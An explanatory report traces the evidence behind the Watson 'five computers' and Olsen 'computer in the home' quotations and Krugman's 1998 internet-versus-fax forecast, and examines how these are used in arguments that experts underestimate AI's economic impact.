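# The Watson, Olsen and Krugman quotations in arguments that experts underestimate AI

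## What did Thomas Watson and Ken Olsen say about the market for computers?

People who expect a great deal from artificial intelligence (AI) often quote three remarks about computers and the internet against people who expect little. Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Ken Olsen, the president of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Those who quote these remarks argue that if the heads of computer companies misjudged computers this badly, today's sceptics may be misjudging AI too.

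Krugman's prediction is genuine, but the evidence for the Watson and Olsen quotations is much weaker. Three terms describe what can be wrong with a quotation. An apocryphal quotation is widely credited to someone, although nobody has found adequate evidence for it. It may have been invented, but the lack of evidence doesn't prove that. A misattribution credits words, or a version of them, to someone other than the person who said them. A decontextualised quotation is genuine, but people repeat it without the circumstances that gave it its meaning, which can make a sensible remark look foolish.

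To tell these apart, researchers look for the earliest attestation, which is the oldest document found to contain the quotation. Its date can differ from the date the quotation is said to come from. Even if perfectly sourced, a handful of quotations can't show how often experts are wrong. That requires a base rate, meaning how often something happens across a whole defined class of cases, such as the share of dismissed technologies that later succeeded.

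### Watson and the five computers

Thomas Watson was a salesman who in 1914 took over the firm that became IBM and led it until 1956. For most of that time, its business was punched-card machinery. In the popular version of the quotation, Watson said in 1943, as IBM's chairman, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, a web page of failed predictions, gives this version without a source.

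No speech or document supports the line attributed to Watson. His biographer Kevin Maney searched for it and did not find it. The IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas J. Watson, Sr*, a short biography on the society's history site, includes the line with the note "probably apocryphal".

Accounts disagree about when the Watson quotation first appeared. Sciencebase's *Predictive text*, a blog post, dates the first mention to 1986 on the discussion network Usenet, possibly copied from a San Diego newspaper column. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, traced it to a 1981 book called *Facts and Fallacies* and asked readers for anything older. The story goes back at least to 22 May 1965, when the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that IBM's boss Thomas Watson had put American demand at five machines at most when the first commercial computers appeared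 in the early 1950s. That version is a paraphrase and covers only one country. For the sentence about a *world* market, 1981 is still the oldest date anyone has offered, 38 years after Watson is supposed to have said it.

Sources disagree about who made the remark as well as when. In the San Diego column, a businessman says "Tom Watson, then IBM chairman" made it in 1958. The elder Watson had been dead for two years by then, and IBM had delivered 19 machines of one model alone. Shapiro's post attributes the 1943 remark to Watson's son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., who spent the war as a pilot.

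According to Shapiro, IBM's position is that the famous quotation is a misunderstanding of what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders at the company's annual meeting on 28 April 1953. He described how IBM had sought orders for a new scientific computer, which later became the IBM 701. Jones (1994), a computer scientist writing in the newsletter *The Analytical Engine*, reports that Watson Jr. called a meeting in his office about the proposed machine in January 1951. IBM named it the Defense Calculator and presented it as a contribution to the Korean War. Before any 701 existed, IBM took what Watson Jr. called a "paper plan" to about 20 organisations that might have a use for one. The company expected five orders and got 18.

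Chuck (2010), a contributor to a mailing list about old computers, quotes the statement at greater length. Watson Jr. told the stockholders that the machine rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month and so "was not the type of thing that could be sold from place to place". Chuck thinks five orders for an unbuilt machine on a single sales trip was quite an optimistic target for the time. That seems right, since most sales departments would be pleased with one order from every four calls.

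The legend differs from that report in almost every detail. It replaces the son with the father, moves the date back ten years, and refers to every computer in the world instead of one model offered to 20 customers. It also presents a boast about sales that beat expectations as a failed forecast.

IBM's explanation remains a good guess, because nobody has traced the path from the stockholders' meeting to *Der Spiegel*. In its favor, the 1965 version matches the 1953 meeting much more closely than the modern one does, with the right decade, country and number. The details of the 1953 story are also somewhat uncertain, since Watson Jr. later recalled 11 firm takers and ten more prospects in his autobiography. Both versions of that story give figures well above five, and IBM also planned for more than that. Jones writes that the 1951 proposal allowed for up to 30 machines. IBM built the 18 planned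 machines in 19 months, then assembled one more from the spare parts.

There is decent evidence that the older Watson was slow to see the point of computers, but none that he predicted a world market for five of them. He had doubts about the 701, which Jones attributes to his attachment to punched cards, and the IEEE Computer Society biography says he let IBM be dragged into computing with some reluctance. His son saw what was happening sooner. When the 701's announced rent more than doubled from its original $8,000 a month, customers kept their contracts, and Watson Jr. concluded that IBM had found "a new and powerful source of demand".

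Some people defend the quotation. *Dr. Dobb's*, a magazine for programmers, printed a variant in which Watson Sr. saw a need for "perhaps 5 or 6 of these machines", and argued that he was correct because the machines of the day were enormous, power-hungry and liable to break down every ten hours or so. The computer engineer Gordon Bell has pointed out that a forecast of five, made in 1943, would have been right for about ten years. These are fair points about early computers, but nobody has shown that Watson said the words they defend, and the *Dr. Dobb's* variant has no source either.

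IBM did badly underestimate demand for one of its computers, the 650, a smaller machine that rented for less than $4,000 a month. According to the Computer History Museum's online exhibit *IBM Catches Up*, the company originally forecast 50 sales and ended up making nearly 2,000, about 40 times as many, although it was best placed to judge the demand. In the argument about AI, a dismissal is a statement that a technology will not work, will not spread or will not matter much. IBM's forecast was a milder error than that, and than the one in the legend, because the company still thought the 650 worth building and went on to sell it.

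### Howard Aiken and the number of machines a country needs

Watson may not have made the remark attributed to him, but other people said similar things. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that a single machine would solve all the problems the whole country had for it. Sciencebase considers him the likely source of the Watson quotation. According to a visitor's later recollection, the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree said around 1951 that the three computers then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations Britain would ever need.

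The American candidate is Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, a giant calculator that IBM built for him. People have credited Aiken with estimates of a dozen computers for the world, eight or ten for the United States, or six, or two or three. Documents show that Aiken said in 1952 that people had originally thought half a dozen large computers, hidden away in research laboratories, would take care of the country's requirements. He was describing an opinion that was already out of date, which people who repeat the estimate tend to leave out.

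The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen found in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (1998) that Aiken did once say that one or two computers would suffice. But he had a special kind of use in mind and was not estimating all the computing that the United States might want.

Another remark of Aiken's helps explain how he could think in those terms. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) quotes him as saying in 1955 that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for making out a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered". Some of Cook's readers took this for ignorance, because Alan Turing had shown long before that one general-purpose machine can in principle carry out any computation. Cook thought Aiken was talking about what was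 practical, and a paper that a reader sent Cook apparently supports this.

On that view, scientific computers and billing machines were separate products, so someone could predict a small market for the first without predicting anything about the second. The industry also treated them as separate for years. Until 1964, as Jones describes, IBM sold one line of computers for science and the military (the 701 and its successors) and another for business (starting with the 702). But customers kept running business programs on the scientific machines, and IBM gave up the division with the System/360, a single design for everyone. Aiken was wrong about where computers were going because he didn't foresee that the same machine would do both jobs, which is different from believing that the world needed only five computers.

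Nothing supports the 1943 sentence attributed to Watson, which is apocryphal. The 1953 stockholders' meeting and the contents of his son's report are well established. The legend probably grew out of that report, and perhaps also out of what scientists such as Aiken, Hartree and Darwin were saying in the same years about how few machines a country needed. If the 1953 explanation is correct, the quotation is a badly garbled version of what the son said, misattributed to his father.

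### Olsen and the computer in the home

The Olsen case is harder because there is a witness. Olsen co-founded DEC in 1957, and by the late 1980s it was the second-largest computer company in the United States. It became known for minicomputers, which were small enough for one person to operate but cost $30,000 or more. The usual story is that Olsen told a 1977 World Future Society convention in Boston, "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home", and that *Time* magazine printed the remark.

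Shapiro also looked for the Olsen remark, and reported in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (2016), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that he could find no record of it from 1977 or anywhere near it, and nothing in *Time*. Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, replied the same day. His message, also titled *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (2016), identifies the popular source as *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 book in which Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky collected hundreds of mistaken pronouncements by authorities. The book gives the 1977 convention as the occasion and spells the speaker's name "Olson". The Cape Town page has the same misspelling, which suggests that its version comes from the book. Cerf and Navasky's footnote cites an interview they conducted in 1982 with David H. Ahl, rather than a newspaper or a programme or transcript of the convention.

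The fullest account of what Olsen said is in a profile of Ahl published in November 1984 by Creative Computing, the magazine Ahl founded after leaving DEC. John Anderson, one of the magazine's editors, wrote it. At DEC, Ahl had marketed computers to schools and then joined a development group. He had been working on two prototypes of a stand-alone computer. One had a small DEC minicomputer built into the base of a terminal. The other fitted into a deep attaché case and had a floppy disk drive that never worked reliably. He had considered selling the machines through upmarket retailers such as Abercrombie & Fitch. On 17 May 1974 he presented a plan to develop them further to DEC's operations committee. The engineers loved it, the sales people worried that it would disrupt DEC's normal business, and the decision fell to Olsen. Ahl remembered Olsen's words as "I can't see any reason that anyone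 would want a computer of his own."

Another version of the scene appeared a month earlier in *Popular Computing*, which was serialising Paul Freiberger and Michael Swaine's history of the personal computer, *Fire in the Valley*. In it, Olsen sees no reason for anyone to want a computer "in the home". Freiberger and Swaine add that the committee never formally rejected the plan, though Ahl could see that it would fail without Olsen's support. They also relied on Ahl's recollection. O'Toole was unsure of the meeting's date when he posted the passage, but Ahl's date settles that, and he left DEC in July 1974, so he can't have presented plans to its committee in 1977.

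All the evidence therefore comes from Ahl, who was not neutral. He had resigned within weeks of Olsen rejecting his project, and had then built a successful career on the idea that people did want their own computers. His account appeared in his own magazine ten years after the event, with no minutes to support it. It is also unclear how a private remark of 1974 became a public one of 1977. Olsen may have said much the same thing twice, Ahl may have described two occasions that Cerf and Navasky conflated, or somebody may have made a mistake.

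Despite his grudge, Ahl also explained Olsen's reasoning. He told Anderson that, "in all fairness", Olsen thought people didn't need their own computers because anyone could have access to a powerful timesharing system, in which one large computer served many people at terminals.

Olsen confirmed much of this. In the National Museum of American History's *Ken Olsen Interview* (1988), he said that DEC had shown personal computers inside the company probably long before anyone else, and that it had "very formally decided" against the general market for them. He said that a terminal on a timesharing machine already gave people everything that a personal computer later did. He also gave a business reason for the decision, which was that anybody could build a personal computer in a basement, as hundreds of firms eventually did, and DEC could contribute more by connecting computers into networks.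 In 1988 he still thought this had been basically a very good decision. Hindsight may have affected his account, but he described the same prototypes and the same preference for terminals at DEC as Ahl did.

Olsen answered the quotation directly on 3 January 2000, after it had circulated for years. He was talking to Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of DEC, and O'Toole's message includes the passage. Olsen called the remark "ridiculous", since DEC was in the business of making personal computers. He had had them at home almost from the start; his wife played Scrabble on timesharing machines, and his young son used the home computers to connect those at DEC and MIT. He had objected, long ago, to the idea that computers would run every detail of people's lives. If you took something from the refrigerator at night, he said, you wouldn't want to have to enter it into a computer that was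 planning your meals.

The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this explanation and classifies the quotation as a legend. According to Snopes, Olsen did speak in Boston in 1977, but "computer in his home" meant the science-fiction kind that controls the whole household, and later readers mistook it for a desktop machine. However, nobody has produced the text of the talk, so its context is known only from Olsen's description 23 years later.

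His explanation also doesn't fit the one occasion for which there is a witness. At the meeting in May 1974, the committee was looking at two small machines that individuals might buy, and nobody was proposing to let a computer plan the meals. If Ahl remembered correctly, Olsen was talking about those two machines. This doesn't mean Olsen made up the refrigerator story. In the National Museum of American History interview, 12 years before he spoke to Schein, he was already saying that people had once expected computers to run their menus and their social affairs, and that it hadn't happened because nobody wanted it. He may well have said such things in public in the 1970s, but they would be separate from the remark Ahl remembered and can't explain it away.

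Olsen said in 1988 that his family had played the Scrabble games on a terminal at home, connected by telephone line to a computer at DEC. He does not seem to have meant to show it, but the family was using a shared machine, which is the same arrangement that, according to Ahl, he thought would make owning a computer unnecessary.

Another remark might be better evidence that Olsen misjudged the personal computer. O'Toole found a passage, apparently from *Business Week* in 1983, in which Olsen says that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business" because people at work need common files and a machine that several of them can use at once. O'Toole had seen only a snippet in Google Books, warned that the details might be inaccurate, and asked for someone to check the printed page. Until someone does, the date and wording are provisional. The content is believable, because Olsen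 reasoned the same way in the 1988 interview, where he insisted that no organisation would leave its important data on somebody's desktop machine. DEC had announced its own personal computers in 1982, so he was presumably criticising stand-alone machines, not all personal computers. In a second snippet from the same discussion, which needs the same caution, Olsen says in the trade magazine *Infosystems* in 1982 that home computers "are in closets unused".

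It is well established that DEC had small computers in the 1970s but chose to stay out of the general market for them, and that Olsen, its president, believed in terminals. He probably did tell a private meeting on 17 May 1974 that he saw no reason for anyone to want a computer of their own, though the evidence is the account of one witness, who was fair-minded but had a stake in the matter. The Boston convention, the article in *Time* and the exact wording usually quoted are unsupported. The context Ahl supplied makes the remark more sensible than it sounds, because Olsen expected people to use computers from home but wrongly thought they would not want to own one.

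## What did Paul Krugman predict in 1998, and how wrong was he?

Paul Krugman's remark about the internet and the fax machine is much easier to check than the other two. Krugman, then a professor of economics at MIT and later a Nobel laureate, published it in the June 1998 issue of *The Red Herring*, a Silicon Valley technology magazine. The Internet Archive saved the magazine's web page on 10 June 1998, so the wording is certain. *The Official Paul Krugman Web Page* also lists a *Red Herring* piece from that month, but under the title "Future imperfect". People still get the source wrong. Mises Wire, which is hostile to Krugman's economics, places the forecast in *Time*, which supposedly also printed Olsen's remark.

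### Kahn's list and technological disappointment

The article containing the forecast is less well known. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998) questioned whether technology was advancing faster than anyone had foreseen. His evidence was *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000, and 25 less likely ones. Kahn also expected living standards to double while people worked 30 hours a week and took 13 weeks of holiday a year.

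Krugman counted about a third of Kahn's 100 predicted innovations as achieved. Kahn was right about pocket phones, video recorders, home satellite dishes, and home computers that people could use to search databases and communicate. He was wrong about undersea cities, radical new power sources, much cheaper construction and housecleaning robots. None of the 25 less likely innovations had arrived. Krugman couldn't think of any important technology since 1967 that Kahn had missed, so Kahn's errors were all optimistic. Krugman concluded that people were living in an age of "technological disappointment".

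He gave two reasons why computers hadn't changed this. First, faster machines weren't necessarily more useful. He said word processing had hardly improved since the late 1980s, and many people he knew preferred an old version of WordPerfect to anything newer. Second, the progress was happening in a small part of the economy, since information technology employed no more than 3 or 4 percent of American workers.

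Other economists found this plausible. A month later, Kay (1998) went through Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* and suggested that electronics, one extraordinary sector, might have misled people about the pace of change elsewhere. Krugman (2016) returned to the list 18 years later and still judged Kahn and Wiener mostly wrong, but granted that they had foreseen the main elements of the information technology revolution, including smartphones and the internet.

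Krugman's article doesn't show how he scored each item, and some are debatable. Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014), a post on an economics blog, points out that the first item on the list was lasers, for uses that included communication. Lasers made fibre-optic cables possible, which helped bring about broadband, so Kahn deserves some credit for predicting the internet.

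A bigger problem with using the list to predict the future of computing is that, by Krugman's own account, Kahn's successes were mainly in information processing. The list was therefore a poor reason to doubt forecasts about the internet, though it was a good reason to doubt forecasts about undersea cities.

### The other five forecasts

The line about the fax machine comes from a separate list of six forecasts printed after the article. The first forecast was that productivity would "drop sharply" in 1998. Krugman thought the good figures for 1997 were a blip like those of 1992, when productivity growth (the rise in output per hour worked) reached 3.1 percent before falling to 0.1 percent the next year. Instead, growth rose in 1998. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 2.2 percent outside farming, up from 1.2 percent in 1997, in *Productivity and Costs* (1999). Later revisions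 raised these figures to 3.1 and 1.9 percent.

His second forecast was that inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999 and could easily top 4 percent. It stayed below 3 percent, largely because his first forecast had failed too. Krugman reasoned that wages were rising at almost 5 percent a year and underlying productivity at 1.5 percent or less, which would raise the labour cost of each unit of output by about 3.5 percent and force companies to raise prices. He was right about wages, which rose 4.8 percent in 1999. But productivity rose 2.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and unit labour costs rose only 1.8 percent.

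The third forecast, that American triumphalism would evaporate within two or three years, is hard to score because no official figure measures public mood. Krugman said that a mild recession or a few technological setbacks would be enough, and there was a recession in 2001. Digitopoly nevertheless counts the forecast as wrong. Productivity growth continued through the recession and reached 4.3 percent in 2002, which gave some support to the belief that America had pulled ahead.

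Krugman also predicted that the number of jobs for computer specialists would grow more slowly and then fall, and that the phrase "information economy" would sound silly within ten years. Digitopoly calls this "very wrong" but gives no employment figures. The phrase has not come to sound silly.

His last forecast was that another raw-material crunch like that of the 1970s would come within the next 20 years. Henderson (2010), who was the magazine's economics columnist when the forecasts appeared, judged that this one had come true, with rising prices for many raw materials and disruptions to supply. He added that Krugman might have made money by accepting a bet that Henderson had offered him at the time.

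### Would the internet stop growing?

Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its economic effect had been "no greater than the fax machine's". These are separate predictions, since a technology can spread to almost everyone and still do little for the economy, but people often treat them as one.

Krugman based the first claim on a flaw he saw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet system for linking computers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* explains that a network's value lies in the possible links between its members. The number of possible links grows roughly as the square of the number of members, so the value does too. A network of *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950,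 so ten times the membership gives 110 times the links.

Krugman objected to the idea that the links are worth having, because "most people have nothing to say to each other!" If most of the 4,950 pairs never communicate, the value of the network grows more slowly than the law predicts. He didn't dispute the number of links, which is simple arithmetic.

This is a respectable objection. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) calls the law one of the most "dangerously influential" ideas of the internet boom, and the Richmond Fed's *Jargon Alert* says there is little empirical evidence for it specifically. But Gwern argues in *Metcalfe's Law* that the value of companies such as Facebook and Tencent has grown with their networks much as Metcalfe guessed.

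Krugman's conclusion doesn't follow even if Metcalfe's law is false. People join a network because a few dozen of its links are useful to them, even if they have nothing to say to the other hundred million members. They also go online to shop, read and look things up. The internet kept growing, and nobody defends this half of the forecast. In a 2023 column, Krugman wrote that he was "obviously" wrong about the internet petering out.

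### Was the internet's economic impact no greater than the fax machine's?

Krugman's second claim, that the internet would not matter much to the economy, is clearly dismissive, but people disagree about how wrong it was. Critics usually point to the size of internet companies. Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner of *Freakonomics*, who noted in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion, which exceeded the gross domestic product (GDP) of all but 18 countries.

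That comparison is weaker than it looks because a company's market value depends on the profits investors expect for many years ahead, whereas GDP is what a country produces in a single year. Some of those profits also come at the expense of other firms. If an online shop takes a sale from a high-street one, the online company becomes more valuable, but the economy gains only to the extent that the new way of selling is cheaper or better.

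Internet use is another, separate measure. In the conversation *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (Krugman 2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that Americans spend about eight and a half hours a day looking at screens. GDP omits most of the benefit they get from this, because it generally counts what people pay for, and search engines and Wikipedia are free. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it omits the same benefit.

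Krugman's defenders rely on the productivity figures. The 2021 BloombergQuint commentary *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* gives the first half of the forecast "a total zero" but calls the second half "completely defensible". It quotes Skanda Amarnath, of the research group Employ America, who said that productivity growth had been substantially weaker in the age of the internet and that critics were confusing social impact with economic impact. It also notes that some people in 1998 were predicting a permanent boom.

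Krugman wrote the 2023 column after readers used the forecast against his caution about AI. He compared growth over 25-year periods, found no great productivity boom after the rise of the internet, and wrote that "by the numbers" the sceptics had won.

The official figures are more awkward for both sides. These are averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Period | US productivity growth per year |
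|---|---|
| 1981–97 | 1.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% |

Krugman predicted that the internet's small economic impact would be clear by about 2005, but the figures at that date were strongly against him. Productivity had been growing for eight years at almost twice its previous pace, and the boom had continued after a recession. The case for Krugman depends on a later slowdown, which he had not predicted. In 2014 he told an interviewer, in remarks that Econlib quotes, that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT" and had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom.

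The slowdown didn't cancel the earlier gains either. Eight years of growth at 3.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent leave output per hour about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and it stays higher when growth returns to its old rate. If the internet caused even a small part of that gain, its effect on the economy was probably greater than the fax machine's.

The internet's contribution to the boom is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can separate the growth that came from more equipment per worker from the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Both sped up after 1997. The leftover part, called multifactor or total factor productivity, is often used to measure technological progress, but it also includes better management and anything else the statistics can't identify. Brynjolfsson credits the internet with some of the boom, but thinks the large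 software systems that companies bought to run their operations probably mattered more. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, suggests that the opening of China's economy, rather than digital technology, may have caused the boom.

The weak years after 2005 are just as hard to interpret. They include the financial crisis, which may have discouraged firms from investing in research and new technology, although growth had already dropped to 1.1 percent in 2006. Growth might have been lower still without the internet. Free services may also have made life better in ways that productivity figures don't measure. Krugman accepts this but replies that the figures also left out most of the benefit of earlier advances such as sanitation, which greatly reduced infant deaths. Brynjolfsson, who estimates that free digital goods are worth trillions of dollars, agrees that mismeasurement is probably not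 the main explanation for the slowdown.

Krugman's 2023 defence also changes the comparison, asking whether the internet did more than earlier technologies such as the washing machine. About one in five American households had a washing machine around 1920, and almost all had one, or could use one, by 1970. The internet could easily have done less than those technologies and still far more than the fax machine. Neither Krugman's column nor the Bloomberg commentary estimates what the fax machine did for productivity, so the claim that the data vindicate the original comparison is too strong. The data do support the more modest sceptical claim that information technology would not raise growth permanently. Krugman (2026) makes this claim himself in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, describing a real boom that ended "disappointingly early".

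### How Krugman explained the forecast

Krugman's first explanation of the forecast was mistaken. In 2013, after he criticised Bitcoin, people circulated the old forecast to discredit him, and a reporter asked him about it. In Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet*, he says that it came from a piece for the 100th anniversary of the *New York Times Magazine*, written as if by someone looking back from 2098. He said the aim was "to be fun and provocative, not to engage in careful forecasting", and that he almost never made technological forecasts and had done so only because the assignment required it.

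Snopes found that the anniversary was in 1996 and that Krugman's article for it doesn't mention the fax machine. That article, The New York Times Magazine's *White Collars Turn Blue*, does have the joke he remembered about skyscrapers in St Petersburg. It also makes fun of the "information economy" and predicts soaring prices for raw materials, as the *Red Herring* forecasts do, so he could easily have mixed them up. A few years earlier, in Truthout's *The Value of an Educated Mind in a High-Tech World*, he had correctly described the assignment as a piece written from the year 2096.

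The mistake matters because an imaginary historian's jokes would be poor evidence of what Krugman believed, whereas he made the *Red Herring* forecasts in his own voice. When Snopes asked him about the discrepancy in 2018, he said he couldn't remember writing the article and must have "tossed it off quickly" while busy with the Asian financial crisis. He said he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

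The forecast fits what Krugman thought at the time, though he may well have written it in a hurry. He said in the 2014 interview that he had been very sceptical about a productivity boom in the mid-1990s, and his web page lists an essay called "Requiem for the New Economy" from November 1997, seven months before the *Red Herring* article.

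## How are the quotations used to argue that experts underrate AI?

People began citing Krugman's forecast against him less than two years after he made it. On 5 May 2000, the economist Robin Hanson told a futurists' mailing list that Krugman was worth reading on most topics, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied with four of the six *Red Herring* forecasts. *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K* (Bostrom, 2000) called the comparison with the fax machine "extraordinary". Bostrom wrote that he would have thought Cisco, the network equipment maker, was alone worth more on the stock market than the world's whole fax machine industry, and asked, "What am I missing?"

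Hanson (2000), replying under the same heading, said that he had also winced at the line and took it for hyperbole. He partly defended it by saying that on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the internet's effect might be closer to the fax machine's than to what many enthusiasts expected. For example, if the internet turned out to matter ten times as much as the fax machine, and enthusiasts had said a thousand times, Krugman would be wrong by a factor of ten and the enthusiasts by a factor of a hundred. But Hanson added that "being less wrong doesn't make him right". Max More (2000), president of the Extropy Institute, wrote in the same thread that Krugman understood the new economy poorly and that his forecasts were "lousy".

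None of the three quotations mentions AI. Cisco was also a poor yardstick for Bostrom to use, because it lost most of its market value when the dot-com bubble burst.

The forecast entered the AI debate in 2023, after Krugman wrote a column about large language models. *Paul Krugman on AI* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the column's main passage. Krugman thought the models in their current form probably shouldn't change economic projections for the next decade much, though they did improve the longer-run prospects. He reported in his next newsletter that several readers had "come back at" him with the fax machine line.

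In May 2025 a blogger used the Krugman quotation against Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who expects AI to add little to productivity over ten years. The blogger objected that self-driving vehicles might change that estimate, since about 3 percent of American jobs were for drivers. Below that, under the word "Related", he linked to the Snopes article on Krugman's forecast without explaining what Krugman's mistake had to do with Acemoglu's estimate.

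Megan McArdle made a fuller argument in the Washington Post that August. Low (2025) reproduced much of her column on his blog as *Massive Bets On AI Suggest Early Optimism Is Smarter Than Premature Dismissal*. She asked why AI was so hard to see in the economic statistics if it was so revolutionary. She gave two precedents, Krugman's forecast and Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

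Most of the column explains why gains might come late. Workers may be taking the time they save as leisure, as her lawyer friend apparently did when a chatbot saved him two to four hours of typing. She also recalled two expert legal secretaries who gained little from word processors. The big savings came later, when lawyers typed their own documents and firms needed fewer secretaries. Her precedents are not equally good. Solow accurately described the statistics of his day, so his remark is evidence of a delay, not of an expert wrongly dismissing a technology.

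Watson's and Olsen's supposed remarks seem to be rarer in arguments about AI. A commenter on *A famous economist once remarked* (2025), an Althouse blog post about McArdle's column, quoted the Olsen line and spelled his name "Olson", as the 1984 book did. But the commenter was explaining why DEC failed, and went on to doubt that personal computers had made people as free and creative as their pioneers promised. TechRadar made the line its quotation of the day in 2026, and Afifi-Sabet's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* related it to smart homes.

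The clearest use of all three quotations is in a business newsletter with more than 750,000 subscribers. Its author lists over 40 dismissals that proved wrong, from Socrates on writing to the head of Blockbuster on Netflix, and follows them with five sceptical statements about AI from 2023 and 2024, including one by Acemoglu. He describes a remark about computer memory as "attributed" to Bill Gates, but gives no such warning about Watson's.

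Krugman's quotation probably appears more often because it is about a technology's effect on the economy, and economists now disagree about AI's effect. He also still writes about the subject, so his critics can confront him with it directly.

### Three arguments and what they assume

People draw three conclusions from these quotations. One, the personal argument, is that readers should discount what Krugman says about AI because he was wrong about the internet. It assumes that he made the forecast, that the forecast was badly wrong, and that a person who was wrong about the internet is likely to be wrong about AI. Only the first assumption depends on the quotation being genuine, which it is. Testing the last one requires knowing how often his forecasts fail, counting the ones nobody repeats because they came true. Most of the *Red Herring* forecasts failed, but six predictions written quickly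 for one magazine are a small and unusual sample.

The argument that a person's failed prediction makes their opinion of AI less credible works only against the person quoted. Krugman wrote the line about the fax machine, so it can't be used this way against Acemoglu. Watson and Olsen are dead and have no opinion of AI to discount, so anyone who quotes them in this debate must be arguing about experts in general.

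The class argument is that experts dismiss technologies that later succeed, so people should discount experts who dismiss AI. It assumes that experts really made such dismissals, so it needs genuine quotations. One apocryphal quotation does little damage, because a list without Watson still has Krugman and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933. The argument also assumes that such dismissals usually, or at least often, prove wrong. A list of failed dismissals can't establish that base rate, because the compiler has left out the ones that proved right.

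Finally, the class argument assumes that today's sceptics are the same sort of expert as yesterday's. Watson and Olsen ran companies that made computers. Their closest counterparts now run AI companies, and they tend to predict enormous effects. Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. A general distrust of experts would count against him as well. Snopes quotes Levitt and Dubner's comment on the Krugman forecast, that smart people love making smart-sounding predictions "no matter how wrong they may turn out to be", and this applies to optimists too.

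The modest argument is that a confident dismissal can be wrong, so people should keep an open mind about AI. One true case is enough to support this, whether or not such dismissals are usually wrong, and the case doesn't have to involve a quotation. Future Perfect's *We've been wrong about new technology before. Are we wrong about AI?* (2025) uses IBM's accounts to make the point. In 1955 IBM's computer division took in $47 million from an air-defence project called SAGE, $35 million from other military work and $12 million from programmable computers sold to businesses. An analyst looking at those figures in 1956 could reasonably have concluded that computers were for the military. Within two years business sales had matched SAGE, and by 1963 they made up most of IBM's revenue in the United States.

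McArdle argued for more than an open mind, which is compatible with thinking that AI will probably disappoint. She concluded that when a technology is truly transformational, it is probably safer to bet on it too early than to dismiss it. Her reasoning is that the dot-com boom produced Amazon and Google as well as failures such as Pets.com, and an investor can lose only the money put in, while the possible gain has no limit. This is a sensible way to think about a bet, but whether the bet is worth making still depends on the odds and the price. Applying the argument to AI also assumes that AI is truly transformational, which sceptics dispute.

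### The argument in "Overconfident Pessimism"

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, made the best version of the case against confident sceptics in *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012). His argument doesn't depend on how often experts are wrong. He had noticed that scientists he talked to would agree that the future is very hard to predict, and would not forecast that some difficult technology was coming soon, but would then say confidently that it was more than 50 years away.

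Muehlhauser objected that these statements contradict each other. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should take both early and late dates seriously. Being 90 percent sure that it is more than 50 years away leaves only a 10 percent chance for the whole half-century, or about 0.2 percent a year, and a claim that precise takes knowledge to support. Muehlhauser thought people mistook their ignorance of how to solve a problem for evidence that the solution was far away. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years, and flew two years later.

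Wright's story illustrates this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on whether a quotation is genuine or how often experts make such mistakes. It works against pessimists only if they call the future unknowable and are also confident that a technology won't arrive soon. As one commenter pointed out, people can be confidently pessimistic about travel at close to the speed of light because they know that no practical source of propulsion is nearly powerful enough. The argument works equally well against optimists, since someone who calls the future unknowable can't be sure that a technology will arrive within five years.

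Muehlhauser also suggested that readers look at lists of failed negative predictions, and linked to six. A commenter replied that some of the entries might have been true of the technology of the time, and asked, "Was there much demand for computers as they existed in 1943?" The commenter added that the lists didn't cite their sources very well.

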